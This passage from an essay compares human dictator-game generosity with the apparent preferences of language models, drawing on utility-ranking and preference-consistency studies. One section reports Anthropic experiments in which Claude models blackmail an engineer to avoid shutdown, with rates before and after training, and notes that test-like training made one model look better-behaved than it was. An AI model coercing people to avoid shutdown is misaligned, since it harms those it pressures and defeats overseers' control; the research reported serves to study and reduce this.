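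Krupka and Weber's appropriateness ratings measure what people believe others approve of, not what they believe others do. In a 2009 dictator game, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told dictators how earlier participants had behaved, what those participants thought people should do, or both. When the two messages conflicted, dictators' choices followed what others had done. A theory based on ratings alone could therefore mispredict giving in a game where most people approve of sharing but few do it.

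People's beliefs about others may also result from their own generosity, since generous people tend to assume that others are like them. Bicchieri and Xiao partly avoided this problem by giving dictators information about others. A harder problem is knowing which norm a dictator thinks applies. She may think the norm is to share windfalls equally, or to leave other people's property alone. If researchers infer the norm from her choice, any choice will fit some norm, so they have to ask people about the norm before seeing what dictators do.

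Researchers could tell a language model in the prompt that most players kept everything and see whether it then gives less. But the model might treat this as a hint about the answer the experimenter wants, as some people might.

### One ranking across every menu

Preference theorists set a stricter standard, under which someone has a stable preference only if a single ranking of the outcomes explains her choices from every menu. Sen's polite guest, who takes an apple when two are left but not when only one is, seems to fail this test despite having consistent manners.

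The usual defence is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome pointed out in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that this can make the requirement empty. If "giving nothing when I could have taken" always differs from "giving nothing when I could not", the two menus have no outcome in common, so choices from them can never conflict. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference.

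That is sensible, but it means researchers have to decide what a dictator may reasonably care about before they can test whether she is consistent. They would also need to test her again later, in case her ranking has changed.

### Four tests of a disposition

The objections to these theories suggest four tests, each of which requires researchers to decide beforehand which changes matter:

- The behaviour should stay roughly the same when the experimenter rewords the task without adding information.
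- It should change in the expected direction when something relevant changes, such as who earned the money.
- Behaviour in some situations should predict behaviour in others that the researchers have not yet tested.
- The pattern should last.

People's average giving stays fairly stable when the game is reworded. Social labels have had no detectable effect on how much dictators give, and giving differs only slightly between ordinary give and take frames. But nobody has shown that the people who give more than others under one wording still do so when only the wording changes.

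The clearest evidence for a stable disposition is that people respond to relevant changes, such as who earned the money. The evidence from prediction is much weaker, because most games predict most real behaviour poorly. Behaviour in the games is moderately stable over two years. These results suggest that many people have fairly narrow dispositions, such as a tendency to give to charity collectors, and a weaker general tendency to be generous.

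Language models vary more from one to the next. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3 Haiku's behaviour stayed steady when the wording changed, while Gemini responded differently to "BTC" and "Bitcoin". Most of the models Ma tested responded to the taking option in the same direction as people, but nobody has identified a relevant difference that would explain GPT-5.1's dip at 2,000 rupees. Abels and colleagues' preference tests did not consistently predict models' choices in social dilemmas.

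Persistence over time is weaker evidence of a stable disposition in a model than in a person. A model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change between conversations, so the same model with the same prompt will give the same distribution of answers next year. A better test is whether its behaviour stays the same through a long conversation or carries over to a later version. In the game where players take turns to take money or pass, GPT-5.1's behaviour did not carry over to GPT-5.4.

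### Do models have coherent preferences?

The best evidence that models have preferences of their own comes from choices about much more than money. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They then asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, usually ten times in each order. To see whether a single ranking could explain the answers, they gave each event an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ. The model should then choose x over y with probability

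P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If x is ahead by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.7, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the more capable models better. These models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

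Later work confirms that the rankings are real, at least within this kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to some of the choices made by seven recent models and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination of model and subject. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had models choose between realistic tasks instead of stating which event is better, and also found that more capable models are more coherent.

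#### Adding a neutral answer

Mazeika and colleagues made the model choose one of two events in every comparison. In their most striking result, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, first on a four-point scale without a neutral answer and then on a five-point scale with one. The model favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but answered "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

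Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers are largely products of how researchers ask for them. That is a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-4o has a firm hierarchy of nationalities, but the forced answers may still reveal slight leanings. A person willing to toss a coin between two candidates may still lean towards one if she has to choose. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not re-estimate the exchange rates, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o would still choose one Japanese life over ten American ones if it could decline.

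The neutral answer adds an option to the menu, much as List did when he let dictators take a dollar. Mazeika and colleagues' test for circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) never changes the number of options, so a model can pass it and still rank the same options differently when the menu changes.

Mazeika and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes chose A whichever event came first, and that averaging over both orders made the fitted rankings much more accurate. They conclude that models pick the same letter to express indifference. But averaging would also improve the fit if models simply had a position bias that decided close choices, as Buchanan and Foster's results suggest.

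#### When the ranking holds but the answers move

Mazeika and colleagues report that preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed stable across seven languages, different phrasings, spelling errors and different labels for the options. Inserting the question into long records of software work also made little difference. Khan and colleagues, however, found that superficial changes altered the answers of five models, including GPT-4o. Reversing the order of the options in survey questions, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

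These findings can both be right because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues correlated each model's utilities across versions, and a correlation does not change if every answer shifts by the same amount. Before that, they averaged over both orders of the options, which removes much of the effect of position. Khan and colleagues measured how far the answers moved. A model could keep its ranking of events while agreeing more strongly with every statement in one format than in another.

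Some of the changes that Khan and colleagues treat as trivial may also be relevant. They had models compare job application letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and expected these roles to make no difference. But a coach might well value different things in a letter than a manager who has to work with the applicant would. Asking for reasons before the rating had some of the largest effects, and a model that writes out its reasons can use them when it answers.

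*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a test that is harder to dispute, varying one feature of a statement and checking whether the model's preference moved steadily in one direction. For instance, a model's preference against an injury should be stronger when the injury is severe than when it is mild. The researchers found models much less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and they recommend scepticism until models pass such tests nearly 100% of the time. That standard may be too high, since about one in ten of the people in Andreoni and Miller's experiment contradicted themselves at least once.

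Language models can also be inconsistent when they assign dollar values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compared numerical answers that should all follow from one set of dollar values. None of the six models was consistent across all nine groups of questions, and the discrepancies sometimes reversed which of two offers ranked higher. One inconsistent group was enough for a model to fail overall, but many of the discrepancies were large compared with the prices involved.

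### Do models act on the preferences they state?

A stated preference is what someone says she prefers, and a revealed preference is what her choices imply. The two often differ in people. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested for such a gap in models by asking about a general principle and then presenting specific situations. They measured the gap as

D = |P(principle in the situation) − P(principle in general)|

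If a model always endorses a principle but follows it in 80% of the specific cases, D is 0.2. The average D was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was smaller for questions about equality and fairness, at 0.20 and 0.25 respectively.

Some of these gaps may not be inconsistencies. In one example, Gu and colleagues asked a model whether people prioritise looks over financial success in a partner, then told it to play Peter and choose between two women. Different answers need not conflict, because the first question is about people in general and the second is about one character's taste. *AI Revealed Preferences* also objects that the experiment did not really test revealed preferences.

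Other studies have found similar gaps by different methods. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that training models to be assistants made their personalities more stable on questionnaires, but that even leading models did not act in line with the traits they reported. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared self-reports with tasks in dozens of models and concluded that the profiles come largely from how they are measured. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the models' rankings were accurate, but the outcomes they ranked highly did not reliably work as incentives for them.

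A model may therefore have a stable disposition to describe its preferences in a certain way without a matching disposition to act. So asking a model whether it values fairness is a poor substitute for having it divide money in several situations.

### Does training in one situation carry over to others?

Developers who want to give their models good character have a practical reason to ask whether behaviour generalises. Anthropic has tested this in its Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can achieve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of reducing this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases.

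Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples of this kind it fell to about 1%. But training on dilemmas that closely resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas but used about one twenty-eighth of the text, and it did improve behaviour in the wider audit. The quality of the advice mattered, as the model misbehaved 19% of the time when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave).

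A model can thus score low on a test of misbehaviour because it has a broad disposition to behave well, or because it was trained on similar dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone there, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An experimenter who saw only the test results would have thought Sonnet 4.5 had a broader disposition to behave well than it did.

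Even so, the better methods may not generalise far. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues used mostly older and smaller models, and tested harmful conduct, not sharing money. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Their explanations will therefore become less useful for learning which feature of a situation changed their choice, and changing those features one at a time will become more important.

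### What has the disposition?

When a person plays the dictator game, it is clear who has the disposition, but when a language model plays, the disposition could belong to the weights, the assistant character that developers train the model to adopt, or the combination of a model and its system prompt.

Llama 3.1 8B gave far more when its system prompt called it generous than when the prompt called it selfish, even though the weights were the same. A description of the weights' disposition therefore has to include the prompt, just as a description of salt's solubility has to include that it dissolves in water. Such a description may be accurate, but we can't learn from it whether the assistant that people usually talk to is generous.

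The trained character is a better candidate for having a stable disposition if it behaves similarly under many prompts. There is some evidence that the character matters separately from the weights. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think that under another name the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In support, they found that training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

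But the character is not fully attached to the model. After this training, the model gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". The researchers found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5. A person may also describe herself inaccurately, but being called by another name does not usually make her a different kind of person.

Users interact with a model and its system prompt in combination, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) gives a reason to consider the two together. When the researchers changed only the setting in which they deployed a model, its ranking of countries changed. A ranking measured in one setting may therefore describe the model in that setting but tell us little about the same model elsewhere.

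Researchers could choose between these answers by giving a model List's four treatments under twenty system prompts that say nothing about money or fairness, and under several names. If the model responds to the taking option and to earned money in the same way under every prompt and name, it makes sense to attribute the pattern to the model. If it responds consistently under the name Claude but not under other names, the pattern belongs to the character. If each system prompt produces its own stable pattern, the disposition belongs to the combination of model and prompt, and a company that changes the prompt would have to test the model again.
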